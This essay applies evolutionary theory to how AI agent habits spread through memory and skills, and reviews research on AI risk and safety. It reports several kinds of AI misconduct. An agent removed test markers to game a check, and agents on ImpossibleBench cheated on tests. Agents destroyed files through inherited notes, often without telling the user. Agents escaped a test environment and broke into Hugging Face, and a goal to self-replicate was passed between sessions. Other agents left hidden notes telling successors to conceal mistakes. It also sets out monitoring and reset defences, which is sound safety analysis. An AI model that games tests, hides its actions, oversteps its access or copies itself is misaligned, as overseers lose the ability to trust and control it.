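A habit can be copied faithfully through a memory file, a skill or a set of weights without becoming more common. It spreads by selection only if its carriers leave more copies than others. It can also spread without selection if copies tend to pick it up on their own. The Price equation separates these two effects.

### The Price equation

Give each agent a trait value z, such as 1 if it runs a project's tests and 0 if it does not. Let w be the number of copies the agent leaves, divided by the group's average. Let Δz be the average trait value of its copies minus its own. Then

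change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when agents with the trait leave more copies than average. The other term, transmission, is the average difference in the trait between copies and their parents, weighted by how many copies each parent leaves.

Suppose two of four agents run the tests. Each tester leaves two copies, each of the others leaves one, and the copies replace the originals. Four of the six new agents are testers, so their share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Now suppose one of the testers' four copies loses the habit, perhaps because a summary left out the note about it. Then only three of the six new agents run the tests, so the share stays at 1/2. The testers still left twice as many copies as the others, but the copying error cancelled their advantage.

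| What happens | Selection term | Transmission term | New share of testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers leave two copies, others leave one | +1/6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| The same, but a quarter of the testers' copies lose the habit | +1/6 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Every agent leaves one copy, and one non-tester's copy picks up the habit | 0 | +1/4 | 3/4 |

In the last row the habit spreads further than in the first, without selection. This could happen if the model that rewrites the agents' notes tends to add advice about testing.

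Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, describes the Price equation as simply a notation for change. It is true by definition, so it cannot predict whether a habit will spread. But researchers can use it to work out what to measure: how many copies each agent left and how those copies differ from the agent.

### Two markets for arithmetic

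The market experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues makes it possible to tell selection apart from changes that arise in copying. Its twenty agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions. Each round, they got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). Besides the market that charged for tokens, the experiment included one that rewarded accuracy.

An agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the token market, an agent paid one unit for each token of output and nothing for errors. Agents there used about 309 tokens per answer at first, so a typical agent would lose about 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth round.

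The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having Claude write a varied version of that survivor's instructions. They told neither the agents nor the rewriting model about the payment rules. The agents had no memory or feedback, so they couldn't improve with practice or plan around the rules, and only the mix of instructions in the population could change.

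The neutral condition kept the rewriting but left replacement and copying to chance. These are the averages over ten runs of each condition:

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
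| Founding lineages left, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Share of the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

The 29-point rise in the neutral condition could be chance, or Claude may tend to make instructions more careful when it rewrites them. Accuracy rose 57 points in the accuracy market but ended only 27 points above the neutral condition, so selection may not explain the whole rise. In the token market, accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition, so selection must have outweighed any tendency toward more careful instructions. Chance would not easily explain either gap. It could easily explain the extra tokens in the accuracy market, so that change may have come from the rewriting.

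The lineage counts also have to be compared with the neutral condition, which lost two thirds of its founding lineages through luck alone. Its largest lineage grew from 5% of the population to 32%. The token market replaced agents at almost the same rate, but in eight of its ten runs every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

The inherited material was ordinary text, so the researchers could read what had evolved. Instructions from the last rounds of the accuracy market told agents to work step by step and double-check. Those from the token market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

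The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and the researchers used a pilot to help choose settings such as the population size. In a real market, few customers would keep paying for wrong answers they could easily check. But companies try to reduce how many tokens their agents use, and on many tasks nobody checks the result.

### The donor game

An earlier experiment let agents reason about their situation, which makes its results harder to interpret. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of twelve agents play a game in which each agent started with 10 units. In each round the agents formed random pairs, and one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, who received twice that amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping its units. Donors could see how generous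 the recipient and some of its earlier partners had been.

After twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote their own strategies. The researchers repeated this for ten generations, with five runs for each of three models. Cooperation rose on average with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell slightly with GPT-4o and showed no reliable change with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

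Selection may have caused part of the rise in cooperation among Claude agents. The survivors were more generous than the agents that dropped out in six generations of Claude's most successful run, but in only two of GPT-4o's. But new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. This change between survivors and new agents belongs in the transmission term. The agents knew that the best half would survive, and they could work out a better strategy for themselves, so cooperation might have risen even if the survivors had been chosen at random.

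The study did not include a neutral condition with random survivors, which would have tested this. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule out a bias in how new agents change strategies, and suggest testing for it by comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

Small chance differences in the first generation may also decide which norm a group inherits. Claude's groups learned to cooperate in three of the five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

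### Traits that spread with other traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market even though errors were not penalized. Pilgrim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between an agent's accuracy and the number of tokens it used. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral condition, so selection did not create it. The model does long arithmetic better when it writes out the steps, so instructions that suppress the steps save tokens but cause errors.

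The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in 1959 and selected them only for tameness. Within a few generations, the foxes also had floppy ears and curled tails. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) uses this example to introduce a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where a trait spreads although the reward does not explicitly target it.

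Their population consists of the answers one model could give. An update makes some answers more likely and others less likely, so an answer's relative fitness is

w = probability after the update / probability before it.

If a trait belongs to the answer itself, such as agreeing with the user, an update doesn't change which answers have it. The transmission term is then zero, and the change in how often the model shows the trait equals the covariance between w and the trait. So selection has acted during training among the possible answers of a single model, even though an update shared by every copy of the model leaves no variation among the copies.

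To test the equation, Soubki and colleagues trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a suggested answer, and they varied how often the suggestion was right. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After training, they measured how much a wrong suggestion influenced the model.

Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong suggestion. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the model ended up ignoring them. With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess, so following it earns no extra reward. The covariance, summed over 100 updates, matched the measured change to within 0.033 on a scale where 1 means a wrong suggestion always decides the answer.

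But following a suggestion that is usually right helps a model earn rewards, so the habit is more like a shortcut that fails outside training than like a fox's floppy ears. A simulation in the same paper is closer to the fox example. The researchers gave each possible answer a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a trait that had no effect on the reward. When the trait was more common among high-quality answers, training made it more common overall.

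The equation's estimates of changes in a second small model's internal features also had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. However, these estimates require the model's probabilities before and after each update. They can be used to detect that an unwanted trait is spreading during training, but not to forecast how far it will spread.

### Why inherited learning is faster than selection

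With inherited learning, a population does not have to wait for a rare good habit to multiply. Lo and Zhao use a simple model to calculate how much time this saves.

In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and an individual leaves offspring only if it has prepared for the right one. A lineage whose members all prepare for the same state dies out the first time the other occurs. The best lineage therefore splits its members in proportion to how often each state occurs. If a state has probability p and a fraction f of the lineage prepares for it, the growth that the lineage loses in each generation, compared with the best one, is

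loss = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

In their numerical example, p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has f = 0.6, and the rest have f = 0.4. The majority's loss is 0.081, so the rare lineage grows by about 8% per generation relative to the majority. At that rate, it makes up half the population after about 114 generations.

Inherited learning lets the majority improve as well. Lo and Zhao assume it closes 10% of the gap between f and p in each generation. In a third version, the agent also generates variants of its behaviour, and an evaluator picks the best one before learning begins. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half.

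| How the population adapts | Generations until the loss falls to 1% of its starting value |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection and inherited learning | 22 |
| The same, with one variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with ten variants per generation | 3.9 |

After 22 generations, learning has reduced the gap to about a tenth of its original size (0.9²² ≈ 0.1). The loss grows roughly with the square of the gap, so about 1% of the loss remains.

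Very slow learning, however, can make the last stage of adaptation take longer than it would under selection alone. In this example, that happens when learning closes less than 7.8% of the gap per generation, because the majority becomes good enough to avoid being replaced but still takes a long time to reach the best behaviour.

Learning also makes the lineages more alike, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. In the Price equation, most of the change then appears in the transmission term rather than the selection term. Rapid improvement among agents that share memories is therefore weak evidence of selection, and could indicate that selection has little effect.

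The model assumes that learning and search always move behaviour towards the evaluator's target, and it leaves out mutation. Lo and Zhao then consider a case where the target is wrong, with the evaluator aiming for 0.7 when the best value is 0.6. The agents reach 0.7 as quickly as they would have reached the right value, and generating more variants gets them there sooner. Their measured performance keeps improving, but their actual performance settles at a permanent loss of about 0.023.

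In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that modify their own code, one agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on to detect it.

Selection can eventually correct the error, because reproduction still depends on the true value of 0.6. But the correction is slowest when the target is only slightly wrong. With a target of 0.7, a lineage at 0.6 that starts at one in 10,000 would need roughly 400 generations to reach half the population. Correction also requires that a lineage with the right behaviour exists, and there may be none if a company trains every copy of its agent with the same faulty evaluator.

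### Why average fitness can fall

It may seem that selection must at least raise average fitness, the number of copies that an agent leaves. This is only certain when copying is accurate. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the result from the Price equation by treating fitness itself as the trait. If copies always have the same fitness as their parents, then

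change in average fitness = variance in fitness / average fitness.

A variance cannot be negative, so average fitness cannot fall if copies keep their parents' traits. In the four-agent example, the average number of copies rises from 1.5 to 1.67. But if half of the testers' copies lose the habit, the share of testers falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and the average falls to 1.33, even though testers are still the fittest agents.

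Frequent errors can also favour a type that copies reliably over one that would otherwise leave more copies. Suppose each agent with a certain skill passes it to three new agents, but 60% of the new copies are broken. Each agent with a simpler skill passes it to only two, but just 10% of those copies are broken. The first skill produces 1.2 working copies per agent and the second 1.8, so the simpler skill takes over. Biologists call this survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it. Memories that models often rewrite might show the same pattern, with simple, robust notes outlasting more useful but easily garbled ones.

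Harris then considers AI systems that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each system gets. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so the usual assumption of small, random mutations does not apply. Average fitness could fall towards zero, for example if each system in a single line designed a worse one. Long-run success depends on how fast a system's whole line of descendants grows, which may differ greatly from the system's immediate success.

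One condition is enough to prevent the decline. If every system has at least some fixed chance of producing an exact copy that will only ever copy itself, and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest level the systems can reach. The exact copies preserve each success while other descendants vary. Saved snapshots and unedited skill folders could similarly preserve successes among agents, as long as people keep running or installing them.

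A system can have high fitness without being useful to people. In one version of the model, a system's resources depend on its real ability plus its skill at deceiving human evaluators, and the two vary independently. Under the same condition, selection drives both to their maximum. Harris suggests that allocating resources by objective measures could remove the advantage of deceiving people, although systems might still exploit flaws in the measures.

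The model leaves out communication between systems and the merging of their designs. It therefore fits a line of separately stored agents better than a group that shares notes and skills.

### How to detect selection in a real deployment

In ordinary use, much of the copying would come from people who see that someone else's agent works better. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models this with users who choose a model and an attitude for their agents. Each user compares results with a random other user and copies that user's choices with probability

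1 / (1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is how much better the other user did. A user copies someone equally successful half the time, and someone ahead by two units 88% of the time. Each choice also has a 0.25% chance of changing at random. The population never settled on one type and kept fluctuating around a favoured combination. Selection can therefore be at work even if no single version of an agent takes over.

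To detect selection, developers would first need lineage records that show which agent, note or skill each copy came from and what changed. They would also have to decide what counts as a generation. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts from a few months to a year. A memory can pass to a new agent after a single session, so records of model releases alone would miss most of this inheritance.

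A hidden mark can sometimes reveal descent when records are missing. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that search for household objects in a text-based game. The agents' software contained a table of likely places for each object. Some places were almost equally likely, so the researchers could put them in a secret order that identified the software without noticeably affecting its performance. They then had language models rewrite the software repeatedly and kept the versions that scored well.

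Li and colleagues watched where the agents searched and recognised 62 of 76 descendants whose marked file had been rewritten. But the mark is easy to remove. When they asked the rewriting model for more general code, 75% to 100% of the rewrites lost the secret order.

To get a neutral baseline, the same study first turned selection off and measured how often a rewrite lost the mark. Llama-3.3-70B kept 99.9% of the secret order per rewrite, while gpt-oss-120b kept 0.2%, because it usually replaced most of the table with a comment saying that the rest was unchanged. A trait could therefore disappear from a population just because its owner switched to a different rewriting model.

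They then turned selection on and compared the results with this baseline. When they used three test games to decide whether to accept a rewrite, the accepted versions had lost marked parts of the software 29 times, close to the 30.2 predicted by the baseline. Selection had no visible effect because three games were too few to detect most damage, which left the outcome largely to luck. With ten games per decision, losses fell to 14% of the predicted number.

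A trait can depart clearly from the baseline even if it did not cause its own success. With ten games per decision, selection also preserved a second table that had no measurable effect on performance. Rewrites that deleted this table often broke the whole file, which made the agents fail. The table survived because it shared a file with code the agents needed, much as a bad note can spread because it is in a capable agent's memory.

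Changing the trait directly can separate these explanations. Soubki and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment on widowbirds, whose males have very long tails, in which the biologist Malte Andersson cut tail feathers from some males and glued them to others. The males with lengthened tails mated more successfully. Since he had changed only the tails, the females must have been responding to them and not to some other quality of long-tailed males.

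Developers could do the same with agents by taking identical memory files, adding a particular note to a random half and an irrelevant note of the same length to the rest, and counting how often people or agents copy each file. Small differences would take a lot of data to detect. For example, if 3% of readings of one note led to a new copy, compared with 1% for the other, developers would need about 800 readings of each note, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

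Download counts from a registry such as ClawHub cannot replace this kind of test. Some skills have far more downloads than others, but that could be luck, as it was when one lineage came to make up a third of the population in the market experiment's neutral condition.

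## Would selection through memory favour harmful traits?

Selection made agents more accurate in one of the arithmetic markets and less accurate in the other, because the two markets charged for different things. Similarly, the traits that selection through memory would favour depend on what determines which agents, notes and skills get copied. If people choose, they can try to favour helpful behaviour. Researchers disagree about how much control people have over this copying now and how long they will keep it.

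### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: developers build many different systems, new systems resemble old ones, and some spread more than others. Selection can act on systems that do not reproduce themselves if developers reuse their designs or later agents imitate them.

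Which traits will spread is more disputed. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems, meaning ones whose behaviour spreads their own information, often at the expense of others. This requires no bad intentions. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mother ready to mate again sooner, so a gene that made males kind to all cubs would not last long.

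Hendrycks suggests several ways selection could favour harmful traits in AI. A company can easily switch off an assistant that does one small job, but not one that runs most of its daily business, so the second is likely to survive longer. A system that only appears useful may also be adopted. An agent told to avoid getting caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes get better results. Companies that refuse to use such agents could lose to competitors that use them.

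These examples show that a harmful trait can help a system spread, but not that it usually does. Boudry and Friederich point out that competition has made flying safer, because an airline with a poor safety record loses customers and faces lawsuits. They acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and even its developers do not fully understand how it works. Memory adds a further difficulty because a user may never learn that a bad note caused an assistant's mistake, whereas plane crashes are widely reported.

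### Breeding and open ecosystems

Boudry and Friederich mainly object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions hold whether a farmer chooses which animals breed or nobody does. But selfishness tends to evolve when selection is blind, whereas under domestication the outcome depends on what the people controlling reproduction want. Breeders made many dogs obedient by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. AI companies likewise decide which models to develop and release, and they have reasons to reject those that seem deceitful or power-seeking.

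Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that selection under human control has no built-in tendency to produce selfishness. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

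In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They warn that AI is moving towards ecosystem scenarios, where even very simple systems evolve to cheat and manipulate. In Tierra, for example, small programs in a simulated world copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasitic programs evolved there although nobody had selected for them.

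Both sides therefore regard blind selection as dangerous. They disagree about how close AI is to it.

### More and less Darwinian populations

Boudry and Friederich base their case on a multidimensional scale from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. In the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution, copying is accurate but not perfect, small changes usually have small effects on success, and individuals succeed because of their own features rather than luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case, because some spread more than others but their copies do not vary.

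Boudry and Friederich consider the most important dimension to be how far intelligent agents direct the process of selection. Many cases fall between careful breeding and blind selection. In what Darwin called "unconscious selection", for example, people keep the animals they like without intending to change the breed. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates.

The two philosophers discuss whole AI systems, but their approach suggests roughly this order for the memory channels, from most to least controlled by people.

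| Channel | Copying | What decides which versions spread |
|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | Exact | A company's tests and release decisions |
| Public skills | Exact until someone edits the skill | Choices by many users and agents |
| Private notes | Often changed by rewriting | The model's edits, searches and the user's deletions |
| Shared stores without review | Exact or rewritten | Searches, and what agents save after reading an entry |

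Selection acts only weakly on private notes, even though people seldom check them, because the notes rarely leave one agent. It can act more strongly in a shared store, where notes can pass between agents. A developer designs the store's search and deletion rules, but nobody decides that one particular note should be copied more than another. People can therefore control which models run without controlling which notes those models pass on.

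### The exchange between Boudry and the PNAS authors

Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, quotes the April paper's objections to the domestication argument and answers them. He later published a shorter version as a commentary in PNAS. The paper's authors responded in July with Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's *Reply to Boudry* (2026), and Boudry took up their points in *What Does AI Want?*

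Farmers have mostly selected animals and plants for traits such as the taste of milk or the size of a corn stalk, which do not help them escape control. The April paper objects that developers select AI for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control other species. Boudry replies that chess programs far surpass the best human players and are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

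The chess example supports his claim that intelligence does not create such a desire, but a chess program can only choose moves. An agent that can run commands and edit files has many more ways to avoid control. It may not need a desire to escape, just as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics without wanting to. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the paper also warns that any imperfect control will favour whatever gets past it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

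Another objection is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can copy and modify a model with public weights, and online platforms may favour versions that hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry answers that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without central control, and that breeders with different aims are less likely to produce one selfish type. If a company breeds an addictive chatbot, he argues, the harm comes from the company's wish for profit, as it does with cigarettes.

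People can breed traits they do not want. Boudry points out that human designers chose the coding tests that decide which agents reproduce in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Yet one of those agents cheated on its test, and the token market's payment rule unintentionally made agents less accurate. Boudry could reasonably call both cases domestication, but we cannot tell from that label whether the result will be harmful.

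In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that people can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this risk but points out that dog breeders worked the same way for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Memory weakens this comparison, because an agent can pass its tests and then change as it accumulates notes.

Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI leverage over people and could help a system gain the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Boudry, by contrast, considers the deception seen so far an imitation of human writing. In biology, deception helps the deceiver's genes spread, but whether a deployed model deceives anyone has no effect on its future copies.

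Deception can help a saved note survive, whereas a model with fixed weights and no memory broadly has nothing comparable to gain from it. Suppose a note leads an agent to report that its work succeeded when it did not. If users rate those reports highly and the harness keeps notes with high ratings, the note survives because of the deception. This can happen without the note or the model wanting anything. The customer service agent that learned to grant refunds came close to this, although it was trying to please customers, not deceive them.

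Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being asked to, or by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that this is not yet evolution. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents but expects any that escape to end up in a long arms race with defenders, as computer viruses have.

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had undergone selection in the wild for a very long time, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues say they meant that people knew how new animal diseases could arise and could have regulated the risks more strictly. They want the same precaution for AI because some experts think society could collapse. Boudry replies that precaution can also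 do harm, as when countries suspended a COVID vaccine that prevented more blood clots than it caused.

Rana and Singh propose a more practical test, which checks whether an agent system can start new instances, keep inherited material such as memories, vary that material, face selection and act on the outside world. An assistant with a private memory has some of these properties but usually cannot start new instances by itself. A group of agents that start helpers and share a store may have all five.

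### How learning could change an agent's goals

An agent's goals could also change without any selection, which would fall under transmission in the Price equation. Herd argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent that can learn after deployment may come to apply its original values differently. Suppose developers train an agent to be helpful and honest towards people, and it later concludes and records that some AI systems count as people. Its original values have not changed, but it now applies them to those systems too. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from.

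Herd also describes "value crystallization". A language model may start with vague or conflicting values, and an agent that reflects on them and saves its conclusions could settle on a more consistent set. This might make it safer or more dangerous, and the result could depend on which conclusions it happened to reach first.

Herd thinks it is hard to block only the lessons that change an agent's values, because they resemble lessons that make it better at its job. The coding agent whose refusals fell after it read its own notes on fixing bugs fits this concern. However, that experiment measured behaviour and does not show that the agent's goals had changed. Herd suggested testing for such shifts in simulated text environments, which does not require very capable agents.

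### Why a rare goal might become common

Redwood Research adds a reason to expect some goals to spread better than others. An instance that cares about the long-term future has a reason to influence later instances, because they could carry on its work, while an instance that cares only about its current task does not. Long-term goals are therefore more likely to reach memory, and many of them are dangerous.

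Its example is an AI that occasionally dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing important about this, but sometimes writes a note urging later instances to care more. As these notes accumulate, the concern grows until the AI secretly tampers with the training data of future models. Tests before release might find nothing, because the AI rarely had the goal then and testers could not easily recreate the long chain of notes that produced it.

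The argument depends on four premises: an instance with the goal writes it down, the note escapes removal, enough later sessions read it, and those sessions adopt the goal. A simple calculation shows how they combine. Let w be the chance that a session with the goal writes a note, e the chance that the note escapes removal, n the number of later sessions that read a surviving note, and a the chance that each reader adopts the goal. While the goal is rare, each session that has it leads to

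R = w × e × n × a

further sessions with the goal. For illustration, let w and e be 50%, n be 10 and a be 20%. Then R is 0.5. If the goal arises by itself in one session in 1,000, it will eventually appear in about two in 1,000, because each case leads to half a case, then a quarter, and so on (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2). If 40 sessions read each note, R is 2 and the goal keeps spreading until it runs out of new readers. In a private memory, those readers are all later sessions of the same agent.

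In 2025 Redwood called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. An experiment published in October 2026 tests parts of the argument.

### Agents that write goals for their successors

Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 20 scenarios, each with two sessions, in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*. In the first session, an agent had a system prompt designed to give it a harmful or unwanted goal, but lacked the means to act on it. It could save notes in a memory that carried over to the second session. There, another agent using the same model with ordinary instructions received the memory and an unrelated task during which it could carry out the goal.

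In one scenario, the first agent believed that a folder of team documents was a security risk and should be deleted, but it had no tool for deleting files. It left a note about the folder. The second agent, whose task was to save changes to a project, found the folder, followed the note and deleted the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

The researchers used two kinds of prompt for the first agent. One stated the goal openly and sometimes hinted that later sessions would need to carry it out. The other described only the agent's values and beliefs. A run counted as a success if the first agent wrote down the goal and the second acted on it.

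| First agent's prompt | Successful runs | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the goal | 58% | 21% (Claude Opus 5) | 85% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Describes values only | 18% | 4% (Mistral Medium) | 62% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Ordinary instructions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The averages and ranges for the first two prompts leave out Claude Fable 5 because its provider's safety filters blocked 15 of the 20 scenarios.

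#### Do agents write such notes?

Harmful traits can spread through memory, but the experiment does not show how often they would in ordinary use, because the researchers searched automatically for prompts that produced the behaviour. Even a values-only prompt could encourage note-taking. One told the agent that it kept notes on what an environment allowed, because similar environments would come up again. Agents with ordinary instructions never pursued these goals in the same situations, as the zero in the last row shows.

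Das and colleagues cite reports from outside the experiment that an early version of Claude Opus 4 left hidden notes for future instances, and that OpenAI models added unauthorised instructions to their own summaries, including instructions to hide mistakes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their test environment and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. They left notes in an internal software registry, and later agents read the notes and built on them. This shows that agents will improvise a shared memory, but those agents had similar tasks, so the notes may have passed on methods without changing any agent's goals.

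#### Do later instances adopt the goal?

The second agents often acted on the notes they read, even when a different model had written them. In a scenario about destroying a colleague's work, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the goal in two of eight runs when it had written the note itself, and in all eight when Gemini 3.6 Flash had written it. A model that rarely writes such notes may still follow them.

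But an agent can act on a note once without adopting its goal. The researchers measured whether the second agent took the harmful action, not whether it wrote a new note to pass the goal on. Some copying would probably happen anyway, as it did in the MemoryDojo tests. To test this, Das and colleagues could add a third session that receives only what the second agent wrote.

#### Do the notes escape notice?

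In 53% of successful runs where the first agent's prompt had stated the goal, the second agent did not tell the user about its harmful action. This could be deliberate concealment, or the agent may have reported only on its assigned task. The agents attempted the action in 72% of runs when they had the opportunity, but also in 32% when they lacked the opportunity or the situation was unsuitable. Such failed attempts could alert a user. Checking the notes also catches some harmful ones, though it works less well when a harmful goal looks like an ordinary work policy.

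#### Do they outlast useful notes?

For ten combinations of model and scenario, the researchers ran up to 100 unrelated sessions after the first agent ran and before the second did. The memory grew considerably in eight of the ten combinations. In five of those eight, the second agent still acted on the goal at close to the highest possible rate, including two where the memory held about 58 kilobytes of other notes.

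The other three goals were the most harmful in this test. In one case, the original agent's goal was for the model to copy itself to an outside computer. Eleven sessions later, an agent recorded a warning that the instruction was malicious, and the goal did not persist after that. In another case, an agent also flagged the note as suspicious. In the third, no agent rejected the goal, but agents followed it less often as other notes accumulated. Each case used a different model, so differences between the models may explain part of the pattern.

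The experiment showed that a note can last 100 sessions, but not that it can outcompete useful notes. The agents could add notes in between but could not delete any, and the harness showed them the whole memory every time. In many real systems, a note has to survive rewriting and appear in search results. The experiment also did not compare goals that concern the long-term future with goals that do not, so Redwood's claim that the first kind spreads better remains untested. A direct test would give agents equally long notes stating each kind of goal, let them edit and delete freely, and count the copies of each.

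If reviewers catch more obvious harms first, the harmful notes that remain will be increasingly subtle. Suppose a store holds equal numbers of blatant and subtle harmful notes, and each review removes 60% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones. After three reviews, about 6% of the blatant notes and 51% of the subtle ones remain, so the subtle notes outnumber the blatant ones eight to one. Both kinds have still become rarer, and the subtle notes would become common only if agents copied them faster than reviewers removed them.

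## Statelessness and memory resets as safety measures

A harmful note in an agent's memory does nothing until a later session reads it. Developers can therefore limit the harm by giving agents less memory, clearing it regularly or controlling what goes into it.

### From no memory to read-only skills

The table lists the measures roughly from strongest to mildest. The order depends on the settings, since deleting everything daily is stricter than setting an expiry date a year away.

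| Measure | What it cuts off | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | All inheritance through the agent's own notes and skills | Text in code, documents and chats |
| Separate stores for separate tasks | Spread from one kind of task to another | Anything within the same store |
| Expiry dates | Notes past a certain age | Notes that agents rewrite before they expire |
| Periodic deletion | Everything in the store at set times | Copies outside the store |
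| Return to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent's state) | Everything the agent has saved since | Faults already in the checkpoint |
| Approval of what is written | Notes that a reviewer rejects | Harmful notes that look harmless |
| Read-only skills | Changes that agents would make to skills | Existing flaws, and notes stored elsewhere |

Redwood Research suggests several of these measures and adds a compromise, in which the agent keeps its memory but a copy of the same model without that memory checks its actions. Notes that changed the agent's goals would leave the monitor's goals unchanged. However, the monitor might miss a bad action because it lacks context, and it could cost more to run.

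### The case for forgetting

Developers learn more from pre-release tests of a stateless agent than of one with memory, because every later session of a stateless agent starts from the state they tested. The state of an agent with memory changes as it accumulates notes, and testers cannot easily recreate a long chain of them.

A fault in a stateless agent ends with its session. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, resetting a compromised agent clears the problem if its weights, memory and tools are fixed, but not if the agent has written the problem into them. Fixed weights and tools also give security checks a stable basis.

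Finally, a stateless agent may repeat a mistake in many sessions, but its mistakes cannot compound, because no session builds on an earlier one.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured how much memory can affect an agent's behaviour even when nobody attacks it. An agent first did a small coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent usually saved a note of this instruction. A new session then received the note and a simulated high-stakes task, in which asking the user or running a check would have revealed a serious problem. In one case, the agent cancelled what looked like a duplicate appointment, but it was another person's last chance to enrol before a deadline.

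Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of cases. With notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet and 35% to 58% for Opus, depending on the type of task. The tasks were designed to expose this problem, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work. Each model did the same tasks with and without notes, so the notes must have caused the difference.

Statelessness does not remove faults that come from training. Liang and colleagues also used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of runs without memory and in 74% when its memory held notes from legitimate repairs to outdated tests. Removing its memory would prevent the increase but leave the original 29%. Claude Fable 5's rate rose only from 18% to 19%, so the benefit of removing memory depends on the model.

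### What a reset has to reach

Separate stores help only if their boundaries match the situations where a note applies. In the same study, notes from coding chores affected everyday tasks about as much as they affected other coding tasks. Separate stores for coding and everyday tasks would have protected the everyday tasks, but a note about deleting a to-do file would still have reached high-stakes coding work.

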